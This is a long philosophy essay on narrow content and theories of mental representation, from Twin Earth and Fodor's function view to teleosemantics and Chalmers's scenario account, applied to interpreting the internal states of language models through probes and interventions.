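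Holism also makes it hard for two minds to think the same thing. Fodor complained that we all have some eccentric beliefs about practically everything, so holism implies that "nobody shares any concepts with anybody else" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor*). He saw no principled way to count only some inferences, because people can think about a thing while holding very strange beliefs about it. The philosopher George Berkeley, for example, thought chairs were mental, but Fodor did not believe that Berkeley therefore lacked the concept of a chair.

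Block replies that we should ask how similar two meanings are instead of whether they are the same, much as decision theorists replaced belief and disbelief with degrees of belief. Fodor rejected this proposal, but it describes fairly well what a practical observer would do. If she could record everything that happened inside a system, she could in principle trace a state's role. To report that role, she would look for the English word whose role in her own thinking came closest. Block accepts that we could not translate what an alien said at all if its inferences were too unlike ours.

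Philosophers also disagree about whether a role is a kind of content. Fodor accused Block of a "fallacy of subtraction", the mistake of assuming that meaning without its connections to the world is still a kind of meaning. Taking colour away from redness does not leave colourless redness. Block thinks this is a dispute about words and is happy to call conceptual role a "determinant" of meaning instead. That answer is reasonable for a theorist, but an observer who asked what a system believed, and learned only which states tend to cause which others, would still want to know what the beliefs were about.

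### Content as a function

Stephen White and Fodor approached the problem through what narrow content is supposed to do. Oscar and his duplicate share something that results in thoughts about H2O on Earth and thoughts about XYZ on Twin Earth. White and Fodor proposed that narrow content simply is a function, in the mathematical sense, that takes an environment and gives a broad content. If f is the narrow content of the thought that each man expresses as "water is wet", then:

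- f(Earth) = that H2O is wet
- f(Twin Earth) = that XYZ is wet

Two thoughts have the same narrow content if their broad contents would match in every environment. Similarly, the word "I" refers to a different person depending on who uses it, but everyone uses it according to the same rule.

The environment has to include a thinker's past, since Oscar would still be thinking about H2O just after moving to Twin Earth. White therefore separated the context in which someone acquires a concept from the context in which they use it. If Oscar has just arrived and thinks "there is water here", his past on Earth determines what "water" refers to and his present location determines what "here" refers to.

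To find such a function, an observer would have to work out what a system's thoughts would be about in every environment it might have come from, and the proposal includes no method for doing this. Recording what the system does in one place would not be enough. She would also need a way to rule out the many functions from environments to contents that could not be the content of anyone's thought.

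Even if she finds the right function, she still has to say what Oscar and his duplicate both think. She cannot say that they think water is wet, because the duplicate has no thoughts about water, and she cannot say that they think XYZ is wet, because Oscar doesn't think that. The two men share content that no environment has yet connected to a particular liquid. English words already refer to things in their speakers' surroundings, so any English sentence she uses to express that content connects it to her own environment.

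Fodor put the point in terms of truth, in a passage that Stich quotes: "what can be said is ipso facto semantically evaluable". In other words, anything we can say is true or false depending on how the world is. A narrow content, on Fodor's account, is not true or false until someone supplies an environment. Suppose that Lake Superior is full of XYZ, and that Oscar and his duplicate each think "Lake Superior is full of water". The duplicate is right and Oscar is wrong, though their thoughts have the same narrow content, so that content cannot be true or false by itself. Fodor concluded that what they share is not something anyone can say. (A variant of the account that uses "diagonal propositions" does give narrow contents conditions for being true.)

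Although narrow content seemed to be "radically inexpressible", Fodor thought we could "sneak up on" it by mentioning a sentence instead of using it. An observer can say that Oscar and his duplicate share the thought that each would express with the words "Water is wet". This identifies the thought without stating its content. But the method doesn't work for a state that the system never puts into words, because the observer has no sentence to mention.

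Fodor's argument also depends on English sentences having broad content. If "zero" is narrow, as Chalmers thinks it can be, then a sentence made up only of such words could express a narrow content directly. The problem would remain for thoughts about water, London and most things people want to know about.

### Putting the content in brackets

Valerie Walker and Stich each proposed adding a notation to English. In Stich's version, a person believes that [water is wet], with brackets, if she believes that water is wet or is an exact duplicate of someone who does. Oscar qualifies because he believes that water is wet, and his duplicate qualifies because he is Oscar's duplicate. The notation lets an observer say briefly what the two have in common.

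Stich tests this definition on an imaginary country where southerners make pots from aluminium, while northerners make them from molybdenum, which they call "aluminium". Southern Sam and Northern Sam are duplicates who know little about metals, and each says "Pots are typically made of aluminium". By Stich's definition, each man believes both that [pots are typically made of aluminium] and that [pots are typically made of molybdenum]. Stich accepts this odd-looking result because the bracket notation is meant to leave out differences that come from the men's surroundings.

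The more serious objection is that the brackets also ignore differences that come from inside people. Oscar knows water as the clear stuff in lakes, while a chemist knows it as H2O. Both believe that water is wet, so the notation gives their beliefs the same narrow content, [water is wet]. Yet their duplicates on Twin Earth would have beliefs about different substances. Oscar's duplicate believes that XYZ is wet. The chemist's duplicate has explicit beliefs about H2O, so he believes that water is wet, though he wrongly thinks that it comes out of his taps. The difference would also affect what people do on Earth. If someone labelled a bottle "H2O", the chemist would expect the contents to be wet, but Oscar in 1750 would have no idea.

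The brackets also don't help with Pierre. In this notation, he believes that [London is pretty] and that [London is not pretty], which is the same apparent contradiction as before. Stich's notation makes narrow content easy to express, but it loses the distinctions that made people want narrow content.

Stich himself thinks the brackets solve the problem of expressing narrow content, but he objects to using it in psychology for a different reason. If the mind works like a computer, what a state does depends on its pattern of causal connections with the senses, behaviour and other states. He calls a classification based on this pattern "fat syntax". Suppose a friend tells both Stich and Helen Keller, who could neither see nor hear, that there is a fat cat in the room. Both come to believe that [there is a fat cat in the room]. Stich could also have formed this belief by seeing or hearing the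 cat, but Keller could not. Their states have the same narrow content but different causal patterns, so laws stated in terms of narrow content would miss much of how each mind works.

Kenneth Taylor replied on Fodor's behalf that if narrow content is a function, Keller's thought and Stich's might have different narrow contents, because the two thoughts might be about different things in some environments. Stich answers that the same reasoning would assign different narrow contents to people who differ much less, until only exact duplicates shared any. He also doubts that ordinary attributions of belief are stable enough to base narrow content on. In an example from Daniel Dennett, a young child says that Daddy is a doctor, and whether we say she believes it may depend on why we are asking. Since the brackets start from such attributions, they are unstable too.

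### Fodor's change of mind

In *The Elm and the Expert* (1994), Fodor gave up the view that psychology needs narrow content. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he now held that scientists have to explain only what the laws of nature allow. As far as anyone knows, nothing could be as much like water as XYZ is supposed to be without being water, so Twin Earth is no threat to a psychology that uses broad content. He thought that if such cases did occur, any generalisations this psychology missed would be accidental.

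This reply works better for water than for the other examples. The laws of nature don't rule out the chicory case or stop an engineer from running two copies of a program. *In Defense of Narrow Mindedness* continues to argue that psychologists should prefer narrow classifications.

Fodor came to think that cases like Pierre's are rare, and that Pierre's two beliefs differ in their vehicles, the internal symbols that carry them. Pierre has two symbols for London and doesn't know that they refer to the same city. An observer could then report each belief's broad content and the symbol that carries it, without using narrow content. But because both symbols stand for the same city, she would have to explain Pierre's behaviour by which symbol was active rather than by what he believes about London.

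## Narrow content as a set of possibilities or as experience

Fodor's narrow contents are neither true nor false by themselves, but a variant of his account avoids this problem by using centred worlds.

A possible world is a complete way things could be. Suppose one such world contains both Earth and Twin Earth, and Oscar has a full description of it. He still can't tell which planet he is on, or whether today is Tuesday, because the description isn't given from anyone's point of view. A centred world is a possible world with one individual and one time marked in it, like a map with a "you are here" arrow. Once Oscar knows which individual he is and what time it is, he can work out which liquid fills the lakes around him.

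### The beaker and the diagonal

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Oscar looks at a beaker of clear liquid and thinks "that beaker contains water". To keep things simple, Earth and Twin Earth are now two ways our own planet might have turned out. What Oscar's thought means depends on which liquid he learned to call "water". Whether it is true depends on that and on what is in the beaker. Consider three centred worlds:

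1. Oscar learned "water" from XYZ, and the beaker contains XYZ.
2. He learned it from H2O, and the beaker contains H2O.
3. He learned it from H2O, but the beaker contains sulfuric acid.

Each row of the table below corresponds to the meaning the thought has in one of these worlds. The columns show whether a thought with that meaning is true in each world.

| Meaning the thought has in | True in world 1? (XYZ in beaker) | True in world 2? (H2O in beaker) | True in world 3? (acid in beaker) |
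|---|---|---|---|
| World 1: the beaker contains XYZ | **True** | False | False |
| World 2: the beaker contains H2O | False | **True** | False |
| World 3: the beaker contains H2O | False | True | **False** |

Each row is a broad content. The whole table, extended to every centred world, is the kind of function Fodor had in mind. The bold entries on the diagonal (true, true, false) give the thought's truth value in each world, given its meaning in that world. This pattern is called the diagonal proposition. It is, roughly, the proposition that the beaker contains whatever liquid Oscar learned to call "water".

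Oscar's surroundings determine which row he is on, so he and a duplicate may be on different rows, but they share the whole table and therefore the diagonal. Unlike Fodor's function, the diagonal is true or false in each centred world, so it seems to be a real kind of content. It also fits what Oscar knows. In 1750 he can't tell whether he is on the first row or the second, but he can know that his thought is false if the beaker contains something quite unlike the stuff in the lakes.

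Stalnaker invented diagonal propositions for another purpose, but he suggested using them to understand the views of Brian Loar, a defender of narrow content.

### What to hold constant

To fill in the table, an observer has to find Oscar's thought in other worlds, so she must decide what counts as the same thought. Ned Block and Stalnaker argued in 1999 that all the likely answers give the wrong results. Suppose that a symbol in Oscar's head carries his belief that water is wet.

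She might hold only the symbol constant. But the same symbol could mean something else in another world, just as the same printed marks could belong to another language. In some world the symbol means that dogs have fur. If dogs do have fur there, the diagonal is true in that world even if the world contains nothing like water, so the diagonal is far too loose to be what Oscar believes.

She might instead include only worlds where the symbol has the same broad content, that water is wet. This is too strict, because it rules out worlds where Oscar's duplicate grew up with XYZ, and narrow content was supposed to be what the two men share. If she includes only worlds where the symbol has the same narrow content, she gets the right worlds, but she has to know the narrow content before she starts.

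An engineer with a list of activations is in much the same position as an observer who has only the symbol. The same numbers could have quite different effects in another network, so considering every case in which they could occur would not tell her what they mean in this one. She could narrow down the cases if she already knew the content, which is what she is trying to find out.

The engineer could try holding the whole system constant. Stephen White's version of the account does something like this by requiring a functional duplicate of the thinker in each world. Block objected that this leads back to holism, since all of a person's narrow contents would change whenever that person learned anything. This isn't a problem if the engineer is comparing two copies of one model. But if the model were trained a little more, she could no longer say that it still believed what it had believed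 the day before.

Even if she solved this problem, the diagonal would be defined only in worlds where the thought exists. The thought that someone is thinking would then never be false, though it should be false in a world without thinkers. The diagonal also starts from broad content, so an observer can't use it to work out broad content.

### Sets of scenarios

In *The Components of Content*, Chalmers (2002) avoids these problems by asking what the thinker of a thought should conclude if another world turned out to be the actual one, rather than what the thought would mean in that world.

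Oscar can't rule out by reasoning alone, without evidence from experience, that the lakes contain XYZ. Chalmers calls this kind of possibility epistemic. A scenario is an epistemic possibility with every detail filled in, and for most purposes we can treat it as a centred world. A thought endorses a scenario if accepting that the scenario is actual would rationally lead the thinker to accept the thought. The thought's narrow content is the way it divides scenarios into those it endorses and those it excludes.

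In *The Nature of Narrow Content*, Chalmers applies this to his belief that there is water in his pool:

- If the lakes and the pool contain H2O, there is water in the pool. The belief endorses this scenario.
- If the lakes and the pool contain XYZ, then water is XYZ, and there is water in the pool. The belief endorses this scenario too.
- If the lakes contain XYZ and the pool contains only a little H2O, then water is XYZ, and there is no water in the pool. The belief excludes this scenario.

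If the lakes *turn out* to contain XYZ, then water is XYZ. But on Putnam's view, if the lakes *had* contained XYZ, they would not have contained water. Chalmers's account uses only the first kind of conditional, so he can accept Putnam's claim about the second.

A thought can endorse a scenario that doesn't contain it. Chalmers's belief that he is a philosopher endorses a scenario centred on Bertrand Russell doing philosophy, whatever Russell is thinking at the time. The thought "nobody is thinking" endorses scenarios that contain no thoughts. The observer therefore doesn't have to look for a counterpart of Oscar's symbol in another world.

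Oscar and his duplicate would draw the same conclusions about any scenario, so their thoughts divide up scenarios in the same way. Chalmers supports this by claiming that if one person can justify a thought by reasoning alone, so can a duplicate. He also claims that if one person considers a scenario, a duplicate considers the same one, as long as its description contains no words like "water" whose meaning depends on the thinker's surroundings.

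The account also explains Pierre better than the bracket notation did. In some scenarios, "Londres" is the name of a beautiful city far away, perhaps in India, and "London" is the name of the ugly one where he lives. Both of his beliefs would be true if such a scenario were actual, so he isn't irrational to hold them.

One problem is that all mathematical truths have the same content if reasoning alone can establish them. The belief that two plus two is four and the belief that pi is irrational would both be true whichever scenario is actual, yet a person could easily hold one without the other. Chalmers suggests using a finer-grained set of possibilities to distinguish such beliefs. The earlier doubt about whether there are enough neutral words also applies to descriptions of scenarios.

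The account also depends heavily on the idea of what reasoning alone can establish. Chalmers and Jackson defend this idea in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation* (2001), partly against Block and Stalnaker. For readers who reject it, Chalmers offers a version that relies only on what it would be rational to conclude if one supposes that a scenario is actual.

Block and Stalnaker think a version of their problem remains, while Chalmers thinks it disappears. I think he is right that nothing has to be held constant across worlds, but the observer must still pick out the right state in the actual world. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares this to asking for the weight of "that thing over there", which could mean a dog, its leg or its fur. Similarly, an engineer has to decide whether the belief she is asking about is one pattern of activations or something spread over many layers.

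### Working out the set from dispositions

Once the observer has picked out a state, she can compute its set of scenarios only if she knows, for each scenario, whether the system would come to accept the thought if it accepted the scenario's description and reasoned perfectly. This requires knowing a lot about how the system is disposed to reason.

To describe our own world, she would have to include all the physical facts, every conscious experience, a statement that nothing else exists, and which individual and time are at the centre. Chalmers accepts that no human could think a thought that large, but he points out that part of a description is often enough. To test a thought about water, she might need only the appearance, behaviour, composition and location of the liquids nearby.

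She would then have to get the system to accept the description. If it is a language model, she can write "the lakes contain XYZ" and ask what follows. But to use its answer, she has to know that it understood the words as she meant them and accepted the description instead of treating it as the start of a story. So she would have to interpret some of the system's states before she could use this method on the others.

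The system might also reason badly. If it insists that the pool in the third scenario contains water, it may have a different concept of water from ours, or it may have made a mistake. Chalmers considers deriving the content by idealising a subject's actual dispositions, but he sees two obstacles. The idealisation depends on what the subject *ought* to conclude, and we describe the dispositions themselves partly in terms of content. The engineer could use a complete record of a network's computations to find every conclusion it would actually reach, but could not tell from the record which conclusions were mistakes.

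Daniel Dennett suggested a method that doesn't require the system to consider descriptions, so it could also work for cats and dogs. The observer looks for the worlds that best suit the creature, where its actions would get it what it wants. But a baby that pulls its hand away from a hot stove is well suited to worlds where heat damages skin, and it probably has no belief about this. And someone who believes that a murderer is after her would do better in a world without one. Critics have suggested that Dennett meant the worlds a creature is best prepared to cope with, but martial arts training prepares people for attacks they don't expect. At best, the method gives the creature's whole view of the world, but the engineer wants the content of a particular state.

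Dispositions might not be enough even if the observer knew them all. Chalmers thinks this kind of content ultimately depends on how a subject's states are organised and what its experience is like.

### Experience as the source of content

Some philosophers give experience a larger role. Loar, and Terence Horgan and John Tienson, argue that what it is like to be in a state can fix what the state represents. When you see a red ball, on this view, your experience already presents something as red and round, and nothing outside you has to add that content. The name for this is phenomenal intentionality, where "phenomenal" refers to how an experience feels and "intentionality" to its being about something. Horgan and Tienson's argument for narrow content has two premises:

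1. A great deal of content depends on the character of experience alone.
2. The character of experience depends only on what is inside the subject.

If both premises are true, much content is narrow. To support them, Horgan, Tienson and George Graham describe aliens who build an exact copy of your brain and connect it to a computer that keeps its inputs matched to yours for a long time. They find it plausible that the copy would have experiences just like yours, which supports the second premise, and that it would therefore share many of your thoughts, which supports the first.

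The first premise conflicts with two older views. One is that how a state feels and what it represents are independent, so any feeling could accompany any content or none. William Lycan describes this view as standard from the 1950s to the 1980s. The other is that a state's content determines how it feels. Its supporters can agree that an experience and its content always go together, but they would say that Horgan and Tienson have the dependence backwards.

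Externalists about experience reject the second premise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Lycan, Michael Tye and Jonathan Ellis among those who use thought experiments like Putnam's to argue that how things seem to us also depends on our surroundings. They don't have to accept that the copy in the vat has your experiences. The vat example is therefore unlikely to convince anyone who doesn't already find the premises plausible.

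Even if the argument works for seeing a ball, it may not work for believing that interest rates will rise, since it is unclear whether that belief feels like anything in particular. Horgan, Tienson and Graham answer that beliefs and desires have their own distinctive feel, and that all other content comes from content that experience fixes. If they are right, a system without experience has no content of its own, so the engineer would have to find out whether her model was conscious before crediting it with any. She might not be able to tell from its dispositions alone.

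### Nagel's bat

If experience fixes content, an observer who can't grasp a system's experiences may not be able to grasp all of its thoughts either. Thomas Nagel's essay "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974) gives a reason to think that there are experiences we can't grasp. Many bats find their way by making high-pitched sounds and listening for the echoes. Nagel assumes that there is something it is like for a bat to perceive this way, and points out that none of our senses works quite the same way. We can imagine having webbed arms and hanging upside down in an attic, but that tells us only what it would be like for *us* to live as a bat does.

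Nagel thought that more science might not help. Scientists usually come to understand something better by relying less on any particular point of view. Anyone can study lightning, for example, however it looks to them. But the bat's experience is tied to the bat's point of view, so leaving out that point of view seems to take us further from understanding the experience. Nagel concluded that there may be facts about experience that humans can never grasp.

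David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow replied that knowing what an experience is like is an ability and not knowledge of a further fact. Someone who has tasted coffee can imagine, remember and recognise the taste. We can't do the same for the bat's sonar, but it doesn't follow that we have missed a fact about the bat. Even if they are right, an observer still can't imagine the bat's experience. If some of the bat's thoughts have their content because of how they feel, she may not fully understand those thoughts.

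Joseph Levine's *On Leaving Out What It's Like* gives a reason for doubt even if experience is entirely physical. Levine distinguishes the complaint that physical theories of the mind leave out something that exists from the complaint that they don't explain why a physical state feels the way it does. He thinks the usual arguments support only the second. A complete record of a bat's brain might therefore include everything there is to the bat's experience and still not enable a scientist to say what that experience is like.

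She could still test which echoes a bat can tell apart, and so learn that it distinguishes a moth from a leaf and how finely it judges distance. A mathematical description of these differences, like the one Chalmers suggests for redness, would give her the structure of what the bat perceives. I think this would be enough for many predictions about the bat's behavior, though Nagel could fairly say that it doesn't tell us what being a bat is like.

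### Mirror Man

In *Narrow Content* (2018), Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne argue that narrow content is unlikely to be useful. They don't deny that thoughts can have narrow contents in a technical sense, since one could give every thought the same content, and duplicates would then trivially share it. But a useful content should at least determine whether a thought is true, given the circumstances in which it occurs.

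In *Précis of narrow content*, Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne (2020) treat a content as a function from an index (a list of circumstances) to true or false, or as something that determines such a function. If the index contains only a possible world, there is a simple counterexample to narrow content. Suppose Varnsen and his duplicate sit in identical offices in the same world, and each thinks "I am in room 250". Varnsen is right, but his duplicate is in room 251. Their thoughts have the same narrow content, so the index must also include the thinker. Similar cases show that it must include the time. A world, an individual and a time together make up a centred world.

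The case of Mirror Man shows that centred worlds are not enough either. The left half of his brain is an exact mirror image of the right half, and each half is thinking "Kit is human". In the left half, the name refers to a person standing on his left, while in the right half it refers to a wax figure on his right that looks just like her. The two thoughts are alike in every internal respect, so they must have the same narrow content. They also have the same thinker, at the same time, in the same world, but one is true and the other is false.

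Jerzak (2020), in *Review of Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne’s Narrow Content*, calls this a formidable obstacle for future internalists. He and Chalmers suggest that the mirrored thoughts may not be exactly alike, while Anandi Hattiangadi suggests that the two halves are in effect two thinkers. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne have other examples that these replies don't cover. Sawyer (2020), in *The nature of content*, objects more generally that Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne fail to separate indexical thoughts, such as "I am in room 250", from other thoughts. She concludes that many of their examples are irrelevant to whether content is narrow.

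Another response is to assign content to Mirror Man's whole state of mind instead of to each thought. Byrne (2020), in *Comment on Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne, Narrow Content*, defends this way of setting up the debate, although he thinks it strengthens the case against internalism. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne concede that Mirror Man would not threaten one version of this approach. But an engineer could not use content that belongs only to the whole system to determine what a particular activation represents.

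Chalmers's other replies are more useful to the observer. One is to include the thought itself in the index. He had already suggested in 2002 that a centre might need a marked experience, and perhaps a marked thought, to handle cases such as two identical red spots in a person's field of vision. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne regard this as an extreme form of relativism, because the same content could then be true for one thought and false for another in the same person at the same moment. Chalmers's alternative lets content depend on which thought it belongs to, as well as on what that thought is like. Exact duplicates might then differ in content, but everything that fixed the content would still be inside the thinker. That seems to me a minor drawback for an observer. She can tell Mirror Man's two thoughts apart by where they are in his brain, though she would still have to look at what is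 on either side of him to know which one is true.

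## What makes an internal state represent something

An observer who has located a state inside a system still needs a theory of content, a rule for inferring what the state represents from facts she can establish. Philosophers have based such theories on what a state correlates with (information), what it causes (use), what evolution or training selected it for (teleology), and how well its relations to other states match relations in the world (structure). Each theory requires different evidence, some of which is outside the system or in its past.

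Philosophers often compare these theories by applying them to a frog, *Rana pipiens*. When something small, dark and fast crosses the frog's field of view, a detector in its visual system fires and the frog shoots out its tongue. In the wild the moving thing is often a fly, but a pellet from an air gun can set off the same detector. *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?* (Bergman, 2021) considers three plausible contents for the detector's signal: a fly, frog food, or a small dark moving thing. If the detector represents flies or food, a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake. If it represents small dark moving things, the frog has represented the pellet correctly, even though it gets no food.

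### Information

Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, because someone who counts them becomes less uncertain about how old the tree is. Mutual information measures this reduction in uncertainty:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know Y. Suppose a moving speck is in front of the frog half the time. An observer who can't see it has one bit of uncertainty about whether it is there, as with a coin toss. If the detector fires exactly when there is a speck, checking the detector removes all the uncertainty, so the detector carries one bit of information. If it fires at random, it carries none.

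On an informational theory, a state represents what it carries information about. To find out what that is, an observer needs records of both the state and the system's surroundings on many occasions. Examining the inside of the system provides only the records of the state.

But this gives her too many answers. The frog's detector correlates with flies, food, specks and patterns of light on the retina. Yetman (2025) also points out in *Representation in large language models* that mutual information is symmetrical. The speck carries as much information about the detector as the detector does about the speck, but nobody thinks the speck represents the detector. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that a system can share a lot of information with something in its environment without having any state that represents it.

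Simple theories of this kind also leave no room for error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes someone who mistakes crumpled paper blowing down a street for a cat. If a state represents whatever causes it, the person's state represents cats or crumpled paper, so it was accurate. Fodor called this the disjunction problem. It arises even when nobody makes a mistake. If a friend's talk about his childhood dog makes Scott think of his childhood cat, the theory implies that Scott's thought is partly about talk of dogs.

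### Use

According to use theories, what a state represents depends on what it leads to. Chalmers says, roughly, that a state represents X when it drives further processing and behaviour directed at X. Conceptual role theories are use theories. The observer's evidence is in the system's workings and behaviour, and she can collect it by changing the state and seeing what else changes.

The frog's detector sends its tongue to a certain place. A fly, a piece of food and a speck would all be in that place, so a single snap gives us no reason to think the detector represents one rather than another. But if the frog stopped snapping at pellets after catching a few, that would be some reason to think it was after food.

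Chalmers reports a widespread view that neither information nor use is enough by itself to determine what an internal state represents. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition and democracy. Use works better for abstract concepts but often leaves several interpretations open. Many recent theories therefore combine the two.

### Teleology

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but only pumping is its function. The usual explanation is that pumping blood helped the ancestors of today's animals survive and reproduce, which is why animals still have hearts. A heart that can't pump still has this function but fails to perform it.

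Teleological theories use functions to explain how a representation can be wrong. Fred Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. A frog's detector can then be wrong, just as a heart can fail to perform its function. Pellets can set off the detector, but it doesn't represent them because they didn't help ancestral frogs survive.

Specks, flies and food all belong in the explanation of why frogs have this detector. Ancestral frogs responded to specks, which let them catch flies, which gave them food. Karen Neander and Ruth Millikan, two leading defenders of teleological theories, disagree about which of these the detector represents. Millikan considers what the system using the signal needs. The frog's prey-catching system did its job only when there was food where the frog snapped, so she concludes that the detector represents frog food. Neander replies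 that a frog snapping at a pellet is working exactly as it evolved to, and that it is odd to say it has made an error. She thinks the detector represents small dark moving things. David Papineau thinks it represents a flying insect.

Each of these answers is hard to justify over the alternatives. If Millikan includes everything that had to go right for the frog to benefit, the content becomes something like "food that isn't infected, with no crow nearby". If Neander chooses whatever most directly triggers the detector, the content seems to become a pattern of light on the retina. Both have offered replies, but Bergman finds no consensus that any solution works.

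Paul Pietroski imagined a case in which a state is useful for one reason but responds to something else. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. They enjoy this state, so they climb a hill every morning to see the red sunrise. The mutation spreads only because the climb keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. Millikan's theory implies that the state represents the absence of snorf. Pietroski objects that the kimu may know nothing about snorf, and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts the implication because she thinks that what a state represents can differ from what causes it. But an observer predicting where the kimu will walk next would do better to assume that the state represents red. An observer would face the same choice of interpretation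 with a neural network that was rewarded in training for responding to something that merely correlated with what its trainers wanted.

Bergman proposes that no fact settles what the frog's detector represents, much as no fact settles exactly how little hair makes a man bald. He argues that this would best explain why philosophers can't agree even on what the right answer would look like. That is weak evidence, since philosophers also disagree about questions that do have answers. But if he is right, the observer could know everything about the frog and its ancestors and still be unable to choose between interpretations. Bergman thinks human beliefs can avoid this problem because they take part in inferences, whereas the frog's detector does little more than trigger a snap.

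### Swampman

Teleological theories make a state's content depend on the past, so it is hard to determine by examining only the present. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, producing an exact duplicate of him, called Swampman, who behaves just as he does. But Swampman has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so nothing inside him has the kind of function these theories require, and on the standard versions his states have no content.

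Many philosophers find this unbelievable. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey of colleagues in which it was their main reason for not adopting a teleological theory. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes a compromise by Nicholas Shea, who accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first but thinks they can acquire it as Swampman interacts with his environment and learns from successes and failures.

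Swampman is a harder case for an observer than Twin Earth, where she could tell Oscar from his duplicate by testing the water. If Davidson and Swampman stood in the same room, no scan of either man or the room would show which of them had thoughts about the room. Even on Shea's view, she would need to know how long ago the lightning created Swampman.

A copy of a language model differs from Swampman because its weights come from a model that went through training. The closest equivalent to Swampman would be a model whose weights came from a random number generator and happened to match a trained model's exactly. On a teleological theory, only the trained model's states would have content.

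A model's past is often easier to study than a frog's, because its developers chose what to train it for and may have kept records. Someone who has only the weights may have none of this information. Developers also usually train language models in several stages with different goals, which complicates that history. Models can pick up new tasks from examples in a prompt too, and it is unclear whether that counts as the kind of learning that gives a state its function.

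### Structure

A street map represents a city partly because the relations between points on the map match those between places in the city. Structural theories of representation apply this idea to internal states. To test for such a match, an observer needs to know how the system's states relate to one another, which she can learn by examining its internals. She also needs a candidate domain outside the system, such as a city, whose relations she can compare with those between the states.

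One firing of the frog's detector has no structure to compare. But the frog has many such states for different positions in its field of view, and the relations between the states could match the relations between the positions. A structural theory could therefore explain why a particular state represents something up and to the left. It would not determine whether the state represents a fly, food or a speck, because all three would be in the same place.

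Different domains can also share a structure. Yetman describes an experiment in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave a language model 60 examples that paired numerical colour codes with colour names, then asked it to name colours from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the researchers had paired codes and names at random. They then rotated the whole colour space, so that codes had new names but the relations between colours stayed the same. The model did just as well, at 36%. This suggests it was using the structure of colour space, but that structure fitted both sets of names, and only the examples showed which set was in use.

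### Harding's test for language models

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns ideas that many of these theories share into a test that researchers could run. A pattern of activations represents a property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, if it meets three conditions:

1. **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
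2. **Use:** the model uses this information to perform its task.
3. **Misrepresentation:** the activations could get the property wrong.

In Harding's hypothetical example, BERT, an early language model, judges whether sentences are grammatical. It wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suspects that it treated "waltzes" as a verb.

The researcher tests for information by training small classifiers, called probes, to tell nouns from verbs using only BERT's activations. If the probes succeed on sentences they weren't trained on, the activations contain the information.

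To test for use, she takes sentences that BERT judges correctly and changes the activations so that the probes become less certain about nouns and verbs, while trying to leave the other information in the activations unchanged. BERT's answers should then get worse in a way that the lost information would explain. Suppose a model has to continue "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing information about singular and plural changes this to 50% each, the model was probably using that information. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, its answer may be worse, but the singular is still far more likely than the plural, so this is no evidence that the model was using the information.

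Finally, to test for misrepresentation, she changes the activations for "waltzes" so that the probes identify it as a noun. If BERT then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, its mistake came at least partly from misrepresenting the word.

In practice the results would be a matter of degree, because the researcher can't check that she has left every other property unchanged, or test every way the rest of the model might use the activations. Harding suggests training several probes for each property and checking the other properties that seem most likely to matter.

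The test also requires the researcher to say what task the system is performing. Harding includes this requirement to avoid having to decide whether a model's states have meaning independently of human interpretation. But it means the test can't settle the dispute about the frog. The frog's detector misrepresents a pellet if the task is to catch food, and is accurate if the task is to hit small moving things.

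Other philosophers question the third condition. Chalmers thinks a good theory of content should allow for misrepresentation, but that this possibility does little to determine what a state represents. Yetman leaves the condition out of his account, partly because representations don't have to be accurate to be useful. A map of Toronto that shows only the highways correctly is good enough for a driver who stays on the highways.

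### Whether language models have representations

Yetman argues that representations partly drive the behaviour of language models. On his account, a state represents something if the state carries information about that thing that the system can exploit, exploiting the information enables the system to behave reliably in relation to the thing, and the state helps cause that behaviour. He doesn't tie representation to a single task, because a map of Toronto, for example, should help explain how someone gets between any two parts of the city.

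The main alternative explanation he considers is that a language model works like an enormous look-up table, which matches inputs to stored outputs. Such a table can't handle inputs it doesn't contain, just as a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 can't give the answer to 13 × 12. Kenneth Li and colleagues ran a similar test on a small model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone, without seeing the board or the rules. They removed a quarter of the game's possible lines of play from the training data, then tested the model on games that could include them. The model's moves were legal 99.98% of the time, even though it could not have looked up positions it had never seen.

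Good performance doesn't prove that a system has a representation, though. Yetman imagines Maha, who is driving home when her partner asks her to collect their children from school. She has never driven to the school from where she is, but she gets there. She may have a map in her head, or she may have a habit of turning right when lost, which happens to lead to the school. We would have to look inside her head to find out which. In the Othello model, Neel Nanda and colleagues found internal states that carried information about each square of the board. When they changed these states so that one of the opponent's pieces became the model's own, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. They also found that late in a game the model often computed its move before it had computed the state of the board, probably because nearly every empty square is legal by then.

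That makes a strong case that the Othello model has representations and uses them some of the time. It is weaker evidence about large language models, which learn from far more varied text. Yetman claims only that large language models sometimes rely on representations. He leaves open whether these are about text or the wider world, and whether any are beliefs. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* goes further, concluding from a survey of leading theories of representation that there is strong evidence that language models represent the world.

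### Measuring how far structure fixes content

A structural theory could be especially useful to someone who has a model but not its history, because the relations between internal states are properties of the model itself. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that models organise information in more similar ways as they grow, because they are all approximating the same reality. Their evidence is that larger models are more alike in which inputs they represent as similar.

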